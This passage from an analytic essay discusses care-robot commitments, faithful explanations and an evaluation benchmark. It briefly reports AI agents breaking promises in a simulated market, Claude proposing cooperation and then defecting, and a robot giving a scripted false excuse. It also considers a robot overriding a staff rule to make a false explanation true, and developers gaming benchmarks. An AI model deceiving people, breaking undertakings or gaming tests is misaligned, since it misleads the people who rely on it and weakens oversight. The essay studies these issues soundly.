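They want to create a sense of commitment, which requires much less than a promise. One party has a goal to which the other's contribution is crucial. The first party has a sense that the second is committed if she expects the contribution for that reason, and the second has a sense of being committed if the first party's expectation is part of the motivation for contributing. Their example is two factory workers, Polly and Pam, who smoke together every afternoon without ever having agreed to. If Polly fails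 to turn up, she will feel that she owes Pam more of an explanation after two or three years than after two or three weeks, and more still if Pam has stopped bringing her own lighter. The water robot could end up in Polly's position without saying anything, by coming at three every day until the resident stops keeping a jug by her bed.

The danger is that a friendly voice and eye contact may convince the resident that the robot is committed even though nothing in its program registers that she is waiting. Michael and Salice note that a robot that did register people's expectations would give them evidence that they could rely on it. A thirsty resident needs that evidence, because relying on the robot helps her only if it comes.

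#### Blame, understanding and updates

If commitment involves being open to blame, a robot seems poorly suited to making one. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) argues that a robot cannot betray anyone in the moral sense, though people often react to a robot's breach much as they would to a person's. Blame can improve a person's behavior by making her feel guilty or worry about her reputation, but shouting at the water robot has neither effect. A complaint can still improve the robot's conduct if it reaches someone who can change the program.

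A robot also doesn't understand what it is undertaking, at least in the sense of knowing what thirst is like. A printed bus timetable doesn't understand anything either, but passengers can still hold the bus company to it. The robot does need some way to recognize what would count as coming at three or failing to.

The hardest objection to the idea that a robot can commit itself to future conduct is that its maker can alter it. An employer can't erase a nurse's memory of promising to come at three, but a software update can erase a robot's promise. No improvement to the robot can rule this out, because whoever controls the updates could undo the improvement too.

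These objections count against saying that the robot owes the resident water, but not against holding someone else to what it said. The care home is the best candidate, because it decides what the robot may say and can send a nurse when the robot fails. If an update erased the promise, the care home can take that up with the manufacturer, but the resident shouldn't have to work out which of them was at fault before she gets a drink.

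In a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Mindshaping*, Dorsch (2025) considers whether a social robot that learned to align its behaviour with changing social norms might achieve a kind of self-regulation normally reserved for humans, and so meet criteria for moral and legal personhood. Such a robot might answer for its own promises. Dorsch advises caution, partly because we would then have to look after the robot's welfare, at the expense of people and animals to whom we already owe care.

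### Making "I will come at three" binding

To count as more than a forecast, the robot's statement has to make a difference to what it does. A simple design has five steps:

1. Before it speaks, the robot checks that it expects to be able to come at three and that no rule forbids it.
2. It stores the undertaking as a goal: bring water to room 12 between 15:00 and 15:10, unless there is an emergency or the resident cancels.
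3. When it plans other tasks, it rejects any that would prevent the visit.
4. It keeps checking. As soon as it expects to fail, it tells the resident and calls a nurse.
5. Afterwards, it records whether it kept the undertaking and, if not, why.

The check in step 1 matters because some promises are defective from the start. *Empty Commitments* (2026) takes the philosophical principle that a promise is defective if the speaker cannot perform the act, and applies it to language-model agents. It distinguishes these promises from feasible ones that an agent later breaks. If the water robot's language model has no access to the controller's schedule, "I will come at three" is empty even on days when the robot happens to arrive at three. *Empty Commitments* also cites formal work that separates what an agent can commit itself to from what it can commit others to. By the same principle, the robot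 shouldn't say "a nurse will come at three" unless a nurse has agreed.

Step 3 makes the promise affect what the robot does later. Suppose that at 14:30 the battery is at 26% and someone asks the robot to carry laundry, which would drain the battery to 18%, below the 20% the robot needs to enter a room. Without the stored goal, the robot would carry the laundry and be unable to come in at 15:00. The goal makes it postpone the laundry so that it has enough charge to come in. An engineer can check that the promise made the difference by deleting it from the robot's memory and replaying the afternoon.

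Other statements are better treated as constraints than as goals. "I will not come in while you are asleep" has no deadline, and it rules out any plan that would break it.

Fernandez Castro and colleagues propose similar abilities for a museum guide such as Rackham, a robot that worked at a space museum from 2002 to 2005. A guide that has committed to matching a visitor's pace should show that it is still doing so, for instance by moving back and forth a little. If it goes too fast, it should recognise a protest like "Wait for me!", apologise and slow down. The researchers had not yet implemented this framework.

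### The follow-through rate

We can measure how well a robot keeps its undertakings with a simple fraction:

Follow-through rate = undertakings kept ÷ (undertakings due − undertakings excused)

Suppose 50 commitments come due in a month. The robot keeps 40 and breaks six, a fire alarm prevents two, and residents cancel two. Excluding the four that were prevented or cancelled, the rate of kept commitments is 40 ÷ 46, or about 0.87.

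The exceptions need strict limits. If the care home also excused failures due to a low battery, and these accounted for five of the six failures, the rate would rise to 40 ÷ 41, or about 0.98, without residents getting any more to drink. An exception should count only if it was on a list published beforehand and prevented the robot from doing what it said it would. The list should include emergencies, but not a low battery that the robot could have charged. A warning helps the resident, but the undertaking is still broken, so researchers should report separately how often the robot gave a warning in time.

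A robot can also score well by promising very little, or by making vague promises such as "I will come later", which nobody can prove it has broken. Evaluators should therefore report the share of promises kept together with the number made and the share that someone could check.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) measured how often language models kept promises they made by email while competing in a simulated market. The researchers checked 525 promises to send money or products, each within a time window they had fixed in advance. The models kept 31.5% of the 467 promises in neutral emails and 56.9% of the 58 in emails classed as misaligned, or about 34% overall. These agents had no reason to treat residents well and no robot body to control, so the figures don't predict how a care robot would do. But they show that a fluent promise can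 be a poor guide to what an agent will do, and that keeping more promises doesn't prove good intentions.

Someone other than the agent should judge whether it kept its word. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes language models playing a game in which each could cooperate or defect. In one exchange, Claude proposed mutual cooperation, then defected while its opponent cooperated. In another, it described mutual defection as cooperation. A care home should likewise check a robot's deliveries against evidence other than the robot's own account, such as a door sensor or the resident's report.

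### What happens when a robot breaks a promise

In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had 82 people play a shooting game against Echo, a small Nao robot. Players sometimes received a power-up, which they could use either to collect points or to immobilise their opponent for 15 seconds. Before the third of ten rounds, Echo told each participant, "I promise I won't immobilize you," but it then immobilised them during that round.

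Echo then either claimed to have hit the wrong button or cheered "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button. Participants received their own power-up in the next round. Immobilising Echo usually earned them fewer points than the alternative (about 58 on average, compared with 90), so taking revenge usually meant giving up points.

| Echo's reaction | What it said after the round | Participants who immobilised Echo at the first chance |
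|---|---|---|
| "Wrong button" | Apology | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| "Wrong button" | Denial | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Cheering | Apology | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Cheering | Denial | 12 of 20 (60%) |

Both cheering and denial significantly increased retaliation in this round, but the effect of cheering had faded by participants' later power-ups. Most participants agreed that Echo had lied, with an average rating of 5.56 out of 7. The rating was highest, at 6.50, when Echo cheered and then admitted, "I promised I wouldn't, and I did," compared with 5.05 when it cheered and then falsely denied everything.

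Most people also kept their promises to the robot. Twenty participants said they had promised not to immobilise Echo, and 18 of them never immobilised it, even after it broke its promise. Of the other 62 participants, only 32 refrained throughout. Trusting people may simply be more likely both to make such promises and to keep them.

The study has no group in which Echo immobilised people without having promised not to, so it can't show how much of the anger was about the broken promise. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites findings that trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise it made to repair trust than after simpler repairs. Such promises also lose their effect when repeated. The World Economic Forum (2023) reports an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then offered an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three mistakes, none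 of these fully restored its trustworthiness.

Echo's most successful explanation was false. It said "I pushed the wrong button" and apologised, but the researchers had programmed it to break its promise. Participants who heard this explanation gave Echo an average trust score of 3.54 out of 7, significantly higher than when it made the same claim and then denied responsibility (2.73) or when it cheered and then apologised (2.88). Echo also said "It won't happen again", which was true. It took the points when it received another power-up in round 8.

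Sebo and colleagues urge caution about using deception to repair trust. They cite research on people in which a denial backfired once the truth came out.

### A false explanation that the robot makes come true

Suppose the timer keeps the water robot out of room 12 at 14:00 on Monday, and the robot gives the resident an explanation generated by its language model, "I did not want to disturb you." Taken literally, this is false. But the system stores the sentence as a constraint, and from Tuesday the robot listens to check whether she is asleep and stays out only if she is. The table compares this arrangement with two alternatives in the same four situations used to compare the robot with a considerate nurse.

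| What the robot says on Monday | What it does from Tuesday | True of Monday? | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I did not want to disturb you" | Keeps to the timer | No | 2 of 4 |
| "I did not want to disturb you" | Stays out only if she is asleep | No | 4 of 4 |
| "It was quiet hours. From tomorrow I will stay out only if you are asleep" | Stays out only if she is asleep | Yes | 4 of 4 |

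A defender of the self-regulation view can say that the explanation given by the robot in the second row is justified because the robot now behaves as it described. If it passes the resident's room on Wednesday because she is asleep, the same explanation will be faithful. The resident cares more about getting her water this week than about what a timer did on Monday.

Someone who puts causes first would say that nothing the robot does on Tuesday can change why it went past on Monday. If the resident became ill that afternoon for lack of water, whoever investigates needs to know about the timer. The robot has also overridden a rule set by staff, only to make a polite explanation true. If the care home introduced quiet hours so that nurses could give out medicines without a robot in the way, the new behaviour is a fault.

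The causal side has the better case, because the robot in the third row offers the resident everything the one in the second row does without misleading her about Monday. The robot should still get the staff's permission before it changes the rule. The self-regulation view is more persuasive for people, because they have no log to consult. But even a robot whose log is missing can say, "I don't know why I went past, but from tomorrow I will come in whenever you are awake."

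## Turning the three criteria into a benchmark

A care home choosing between two robots might ask which of them explains itself better. To find out, it would need a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are common in computing. Someone with a new database system, for example, can download a standard dataset and a list of queries, run the queries and compare the results with those of other systems.

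A benchmark for explanations needs fixed cases, ground truth (a record of what caused the behaviour in each case), a rule for scoring answers, and a baseline. For predictions, the baseline is how well people predict the robot's behaviour without an explanation.

Ground truth is harder to supply for robots than for databases. A database benchmark can include the right answers because every database should return the same answer to the same query. Two robots in the same corridor may pass room 12 for different reasons, so researchers can fix the situations and questions in advance but have to establish the right answers separately for each robot.

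### Why researchers usually hand out questionnaires

Kahn, Ishiguro and colleagues (2007), in *What is a human?*, brought the idea of a benchmark from computing to human-robot interaction. To measure success in building humanlike robots, they proposed nine "psychological benchmarks": autonomy, imitation, intrinsic moral value, moral accountability, privacy, reciprocity, conventionality, creativity and authenticity of relation. Each is a category of interaction that captures something fundamental about human life and that researchers can turn into testable claims. For autonomy, they imagine a household robot that reads its owner's email and announces that phoning Mum should be the priority this evening. They ask whether the owner accepts the robot's claim to be autonomous or tells it that it has overstepped.

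These are benchmarks only in a loose sense. Kahn and colleagues offered them as a partial list, deliberately kept them more abstract than a measurement scale, and gave no common set of cases or scoring rule. They also concern what people attribute to a robot, which the paper separates from what the robot is. A robot could do well on most of them while giving false explanations of everything it did.

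The paper is more helpful on how to ask questions. Someone who objects to hitting a humanoid robot with a baseball bat may care about the robot, or only about what it cost. Members of the team had met the same problem when they studied whether children value nature for its own sake. They solved it by asking children about aliens who harm animals and trees on an Earth without people, where no human interests are at stake, and had begun to try a version with a robot. The method resembles an intervention because it removes one possible cause of the children's answer to see whether the answer changes.

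Questionnaires nevertheless became the usual instrument. Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, reviewed 32 papers on robots and on-screen characters that explain or signal what they are doing. They sorted the measures into trust, robustness (avoiding failures) and efficiency (finishing quickly). Trust received the most attention, and researchers measured it with self-report scales that they had often made up themselves. A count of the papers in the review's summary gives these results for the effect of explainability:

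| Measure | Positive effect | No significant effect | No statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Robustness | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Efficiency | 3 | 4 | 2 |

None of the papers reported a negative effect on trust or robustness, which may partly reflect publication bias. More importantly, none of the three measures covers whether the explanations were true. Greater trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it. The studies are also hard to compare because researchers use the same words to mean different things. In one study, "accuracy" meant how well a robot performed after a lesson, and in another it meant how well people thought they could predict its moves.

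Practice has changed little since then. In *A Multi-Modal Explainability Approach for Human-Aware Robots in Multi-Party Conversation* (2024), people watched videos of a robot and rated its explanations on seven-point scales. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) used five-point scales after each trial, with 14 items on trust and seven on the quality of the explanations. Both studies used or adapted standard kinds of item, which are a sensible way to find out whether people feel they understand but can't detect a convincing rationalization.

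Researchers have good practical reasons for this habit. A questionnaire takes a few minutes, works with any robot and requires no access to its software. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) adds that evaluation methods depend heavily on the task and context, so the field has no standard procedure. Researchers can also count turns in a conversation, time the interaction or record whether the task succeeded, but none of these requires them to know why the robot acted as it did.

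In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden operator controls the robot while participants believe that it is acting alone. In *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues criticise this method for giving people false beliefs about what robots can do. The method also makes causal fidelity nearly meaningless, because the true explanation for most of the robot's actions would be that the operator chose them.

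### Eight kinds of answer

Scoring each criterion as pass or fail gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. In the table, quiet hours, which end at 15:00, keep the water robot out of room 12 at 14:00. The door is open, and the battery is at 60% unless the table gives another figure. An answer passes on fidelity if everything it cites is a cause of the robot going past, even if it leaves out another cause.

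| Faithful | Relevant | Reliable | Question and answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | "Why didn't you come in?" "It is quiet hours until three." | It comes soon after three |
| Yes | Yes | No | "Why didn't you come in?" "It is quiet hours until three." (Battery at 15%) | She waits, and nothing comes at three |
| Yes | No | Yes | "Why didn't you tell me you were going past?" "It is quiet hours until three." | It comes soon after three, but she doesn't know why it kept silent |
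| Yes | No | No | "Why didn't you come in?" "My quiet flag is set." | She turns off her radio and expects it to come in, but it goes past again |
| No | Yes | Yes | "Why didn't you come in?" "My motors have to cool down until three." | It comes soon after three |
| No | Yes | No | "Why didn't you come in?" "I did not want to disturb you." | She calls out that she is awake, and it goes past again |
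| No | No | Yes | "Why didn't you tell me you were going past?" "My motors have to cool down until three." | It comes soon after three |
| No | No | No | "Why didn't you tell me you were going past?" "My battery is flat, so I have finished for today." | She gives up on it, and it comes in at 15:05 |

Allowing a false statement to count as an answer is more useful for testing, because it separates a robot that misunderstood the question from one that understood it and gave a false reply. If only true statements could count as answers, no false statement could be relevant, and only six combinations of the three criteria would be possible.

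The story about the motors is the most dangerous reply to "why didn't you come in?" because the falsehood may go unnoticed for months. The resident is satisfied and her water arrives when she expects it, so nobody has a reason to check the log.

The answer "It is quiet hours until three", from a robot with a low battery, is dangerous for a different reason. Checking the log would confirm that it names a real cause, yet the resident goes thirsty because she believed it. If the robot were delivering medicine, this could be the worst answer in the table. The answer that fails on every criterion is less worrying, since she will discover within the hour that the robot hasn't finished for the day.

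### From a recorded afternoon to a score

Suppose researchers want to compare two programs that explain the water robot's behaviour. One reads the controller's log, and the other is a language model that guesses. Both programs explain the same controller, so the researchers only have to establish the causes of its behaviour once. They could proceed as follows.

1. Record 40 episodes over several weeks, and save the sensor readings, settings, software version and any random numbers that the controller used. Include ordinary rounds as well as staged ones, such as a low battery during quiet hours.
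2. Replay each episode unchanged to make sure that the robot does the same thing again. Then replay it with each condition changed, each pair changed and all three changed. That makes 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 altered replays per episode, or 280 in total. If the order of the program's checks matters, also hold the relevant facts as they actually were, as Halpern's definition requires.
3. Ask residents, relatives, nurses and technicians what they want to know about the episodes, what they had expected to happen and what they need to do next.
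4. Have each program answer the questions. Two people who don't know which program wrote an answer list the factors it cites, and the researchers compare this list with the causes from step 2 to calculate precision and recall.
5. Give listeners something to do after they hear an answer. A nurse has to get the robot into room 12 before three, a technician has to decide whether a part is broken, and a resident has to choose between waiting and ringing. Record how many succeed and how long they take.
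6. Describe situations that neither the listeners nor the developers have seen, and ask what the robot will do. Compare the share of correct predictions with that of people who heard no explanation.
7. Over the following month, use a door sensor to check whether the robot kept any undertakings that its answers contained. Repeat step 6 after every software update.

The replays take little computation for a robot with three conditions. With ten, there would be 1,023 possible combinations of changes per episode, though testing only single changes and pairs would take 55 replays. A robot with a learned controller also needs a good simulator.

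Step 3 is easy to neglect. Researchers who write the questions themselves will tend to think of ones their own robot can answer. User questions from a dataset such as the one in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) could supplement those from the care home, but they can't show what this particular nurse already knows about room 14.

In step 6, some of the unseen situations must involve a change to the real cause. Otherwise, the story about the motors will score as well as the true explanation. The researchers should also include, as a second baseline, a card on the robot's chest that lists its three conditions. A program that scores no higher than the card is not worth buying, because the care home could print the card itself.

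#### How many people does the prediction test need?

Suppose that 60% of people predict correctly without an explanation, and that the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 75%. Each person answers one question. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² ÷ (*b* − *a*)²

Here *a* is 0.60, *b* is 0.75 and *p* is their average, 0.675. The number 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The number 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The calculation gives:

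n = (1.298 + 0.549)² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 152

The researchers therefore need about 304 people in total, split into two groups, which is far more than most studies of robot explanations have had. With about 30 people per group, as in the experiment with the robot in the university entrance hall, they could reliably detect a rise from 60% only if it reached about 90%. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take about 1,470 people per group.

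Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each person answers ten questions and the correlation between any two of their answers is 0.2, the researchers need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many answers as they would if each came from a different person. They therefore need about 426 answers, or 43 people, per group. They should also vary the situations, since a result from ten situations may depend on which ten they picked.

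### Adding up the scores

A weighted sum of the three criteria gives a buyer the single number they would like, but it can also reward a pleasing but false explanation. The scores below are invented and use precision as the measure of fidelity. The false answers predict well because most of the test situations are ordinary afternoons.

| Answer | Fidelity | Relevance | Prediction | Equal weights | Fidelity counts for half | At least 0.7 on each |
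|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is quiet hours until three" | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.90 | Pass |
| "Quiet flag set by schedule" | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Fail |
| "I'm so sorry, my motors have to cool down until three" | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.46 | Fail |
| "It is quiet hours, and my motors have to cool down until three" | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.71 | Fail |

With equal weights, the apology about the motors scores higher than the clumsy but true answer about the quiet flag. Giving fidelity half the weight puts the apology last. But the answer that mixes a real cause with an invented one still scores slightly higher than the clumsy true one, so a developer could raise a robot's score by adding a sympathetic falsehood to a true explanation.

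A minimum on each criterion prevents this, because a charming explanation with a precision of 0.5 still fails. But if the minimum is 0.7, a score of 0.69 is treated the same as 0.1, and the answers that pass aren't ranked. Someone also has to choose the minimum, and 0.7 is surely too low for precision if it allows three in ten of the causes a robot cites to be false.

Arnold and colleagues face a similar choice when they decide how a robot should weigh its goals. They give each goal a priority and a weight. Goals with the same priority can be traded against each other according to their weights, but the robot can't violate a higher-priority goal to satisfy any number of lower-priority ones. In their example, a robot has to leave a shop with as many items as possible without shoplifting. It can afford either the glasses or the watch, so it buys one and leaves the other. If the two goals had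 the same priority, a large enough reward for the second item could make stealing worthwhile.

Applied strictly to explanations, this approach would rank a robot with a precision of 0.99 above one with 0.98, even if nobody could understand the first robot's explanations. It is more sensible to set a minimum for precision and then report relevance and prediction separately. The benchmark should give separate scores for residents, nurses and technicians, with margins of error, because an average could hide a robot that explains itself well only to technicians. A care home that wants a single number can then choose its own weights for combining the scores of the robots that meet the minimum.

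### Is the list of criteria complete?

Arnold and colleagues require explanations to be accurate about purposes and norms as well as causes. Purposes matter especially when something goes wrong. If a robot drops a cup, a listener has to know what it was trying to do to tell whether it fumbled the cup or let go because it misheard an instruction. If the purpose is a state in the robot's program, it doesn't need a separate criterion, because researchers can test it like any other cause. Whether the answer should mention the purpose depends on what the listener asked.

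Norms are harder to fit into the benchmark, because an explanation can meet all three criteria while the robot does something dangerous. Arnold and colleagues describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that stopped at a dropped kerb to wait for the crossing light, trapping a student in a wheelchair at the street corner. "I am waiting for the light" would have been faithful, answered "why have you stopped there?" and let her predict when the robot would move.

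That explanation should pass the criteria, since an honest account of bad conduct helps people correct it. But a care home that looks only at explanation scores could buy a robot that behaves badly but explains its behaviour well, so the home also needs a separate test of how the robot behaves.

Timing is another candidate. Arnold and colleagues point out that people in a street or a hospital room can't wait for a full audit, and that a robot moving down a hall needn't explain every turn. The protocol captures part of this if the nurse's task is timed, because a late answer won't help her, but it misses explanations nobody requested. In *Artificial agents' explainability to support trust*, Papagni, de Pagter and colleagues (2022) argue that trust is most at stake when people first meet an artificial agent and when it behaves unexpectedly. A complete benchmark would therefore include some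 episodes in which the robot should speak before anyone asks and others in which it should keep quiet.

#### Trust that fits the robot

Many researchers would add calibrated trust, which means relying on a robot only as far as it deserves. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, call confidence "justified" if the robot's actual capabilities meet people's expectations and it communicates enough for them to understand its behaviour.

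Calibration is easy to measure in the care home. Suppose a resident decides on each of 20 afternoons whether to wait for the robot or ring for a nurse, and the robot comes on 12 of them. She would wait in vain eight times if she always waited, and make 12 unnecessary calls if she always rang. Researchers can report how often she waits when the robot will come and how often she rings when it won't. A resident who always waits would probably score highest on a trust questionnaire.

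This is better treated as an outcome than as a fourth criterion, because it depends on much more than explanations. Malle and colleagues describe how people who see one ability in a robot infer others that would accompany it in a human. A robot that can tutor a child may not notice that the child is choking on a toy. Similarly, a resident who hears a fluent and true account of quiet hours may conclude that the robot would notice if she fell.

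The prediction test should therefore include a few questions about abilities that the explanation didn't mention. If residents who hear an explanation are more likely to expect help after a fall than those who hear nothing, the explanation has done harm that the three scores don't measure. The robot could say what it can't do, but Malle and colleagues doubt that explicit information can always overcome such inferences. They add that talking about capabilities may even make people suspect that something is wrong.

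### What IEEE 7001 asks of a robot

An existing standard partly overlaps with these criteria. *IEEE P7001*, by Winfield, Booth and colleagues, described a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems in July 2021. The engineering association IEEE later published the standard as IEEE 7001-2021, and some details may have changed. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of an action, and meaningful to the recipient. This definition combines rough equivalents of causal fidelity and explainee relevance.

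The draft sets a separate scale of levels for each of five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Two of these scales are particularly relevant to explanations.

| Level | What users get | What accident investigators get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the situation around the robot |
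| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The users' scale moves from explaining the past at level 3 to predicting behaviour at level 4, which roughly matches the difference between causal fidelity and prospective reliability. But its levels are not cumulative, so a robot could have the level 4 function without the level 3 function.

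A robot meets a level if it demonstrably has the required feature. A robot that answers "why did you just do that?" with a rationalization has the feature. Its answers would violate the draft's requirement of honesty, but the levels don't measure how often they do. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered user levels 3 and 4 to be beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models have since made it easy to add a function that answers such questions, but they haven't made it easy to ensure that the answers are true.

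The scale for investigators could help with this, because a robot at level 4 logs the reasons for its decisions and an evaluator can compare the log with what the robot tells users. If a manufacturer offers residents a why-function without such a log, the explanations are much harder to check. The draft treats the groups as independent and doesn't require the two features to go together, but a care home could insist on both.

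In a worked example by Winfield and colleagues, a fictional company designs a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes. The company decides that users need only a manual and an interactive guide, and that the robot's log needn't include reasons, because the robot has few behaviours and indicates them with lights and sounds. The draft recommends basing the choice of level on an assessment of the ethical risks. People depend on the water robot for drinks, so its maker couldn't rely on simplicity alone to justify the same choices, even though the robot has only three conditions for entering a room.

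A robot counts as compliant if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Winfield and colleagues therefore warn that simply calling a system compliant would be misleading, and they want a separate result for each group. This supports reporting explanation scores as a profile.

*IEEE 7001* and a benchmark would serve different purposes. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) distinguishes standards that specify requirements from those that specify a test method. A benchmark is closer to a test method, and could establish whether a level 3 function gives good answers. Schor, Norval and colleagues, who used IEEE 7001 in a study with designers, note that researchers don't yet understand how well transparency standards help people build transparent systems.

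### Cost, gaming and the next care home

The protocol takes a lot of work. A small manufacturer could need months to find 304 people, most of whom should resemble the residents and staff of a care home. But it need not repeat all of this work for every update. Once the episodes exist, a computer can run the 280 replays overnight, and a program can compare the causes with the factors that an answer cites. The manufacturer can repeat this check for each release and save the human tests for major changes. Several manufacturers could also share situations and questions. The workload remains a problem for a robot with a learned controller and no good simulator, and its maker should admit that nobody has measured the fidelity of its explanations.

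Developers may also tune their systems to the test. If they know the 40 episodes, they can write an excellent answer for each and leave the system to guess in every other situation. Evaluators can make this harder by keeping some episodes secret, replacing episodes regularly and changing the real cause in familiar ones. For example, a program that has memorised "it is quiet hours" for an afternoon in room 12 will still give that answer after the evaluator switches off quiet hours and shuts the door.

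Using several measures also helps. If a robot achieved high precision by citing only the one cause it is sure of, its explanations would do badly on prediction in cases with two causes. Some tuning to the benchmark would even be welcome. If a manufacturer simplifies the robot's rules because the complicated ones are hard to explain, residents benefit, as long as the robot still does its job.

The results may not transfer to other settings. Wallkötter and colleagues found little research on how well any given way of explaining behaviour works across different scenarios. A robot that explains itself well in a laboratory corridor may do badly in a care home where residents are hard of hearing and doors stick.

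Evaluators can estimate the size of this problem by keeping one or more care homes out of the development process. If residents predict the robot correctly 78% of the time in the homes where it was developed and 66% in a new one, the buyer of a robot for another home should give more weight to the lower figure. This test won't reveal every problem. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* observes that measures often capture only what the researchers intended to measure, so evaluators should also collect written accounts of explanations that went wrong, including those that fit none of the criteria, and turn some of them into new test cases.

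### What to build into the robot

For anyone to be able to test a robot's explanations, the robot needs a causal log that records which conditions the controller checked, in what order, what it found and what it decided. A video of the corridor would show the robot going past but not why. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* mentions a draft open standard for an "Ethical Black Box" for social robots, and a common format would let evaluators use the same tools on different robots. The log should hold no more about residents than it needs. The entry "Door of room 12 open" is enough to explain the robot's decision without an image of the person in bed.

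Every log entry and explanation should also carry a version stamp that identifies the software and settings in force at the time. Without it, an engineer can't tell whether an explanation was wrong when it was given or has since gone out of date. The stamp needs to cover settings because a nurse can change quiet hours on the tablet without installing new software.

The program should keep the content of an explanation separate from its wording. One part selects the causes from the log, adds any undertakings that the controller has accepted, and writes them all in a fixed form, such as "cause: quiet hours; ends: 15:00; undertaking: none". A language model then turns this into a sentence for the resident or the nurse. Before the robot speaks, another program lists the claims in the sentence and compares them with the fixed form. If the language model has added "I will come at three", the check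 will find an undertaking that is not in the fixed form, and the robot can use a plain template instead.

This separation also saves work when the robot is updated. If the manufacturer replaces the language model but leaves the controller alone, evaluators can keep the episodes and the causes they have established. They only need to test whether the new sentences match the content, and whether people understand and predict the robot as well as before. If the controller changes, they have to replay the episodes to find out whether the old causes still hold.
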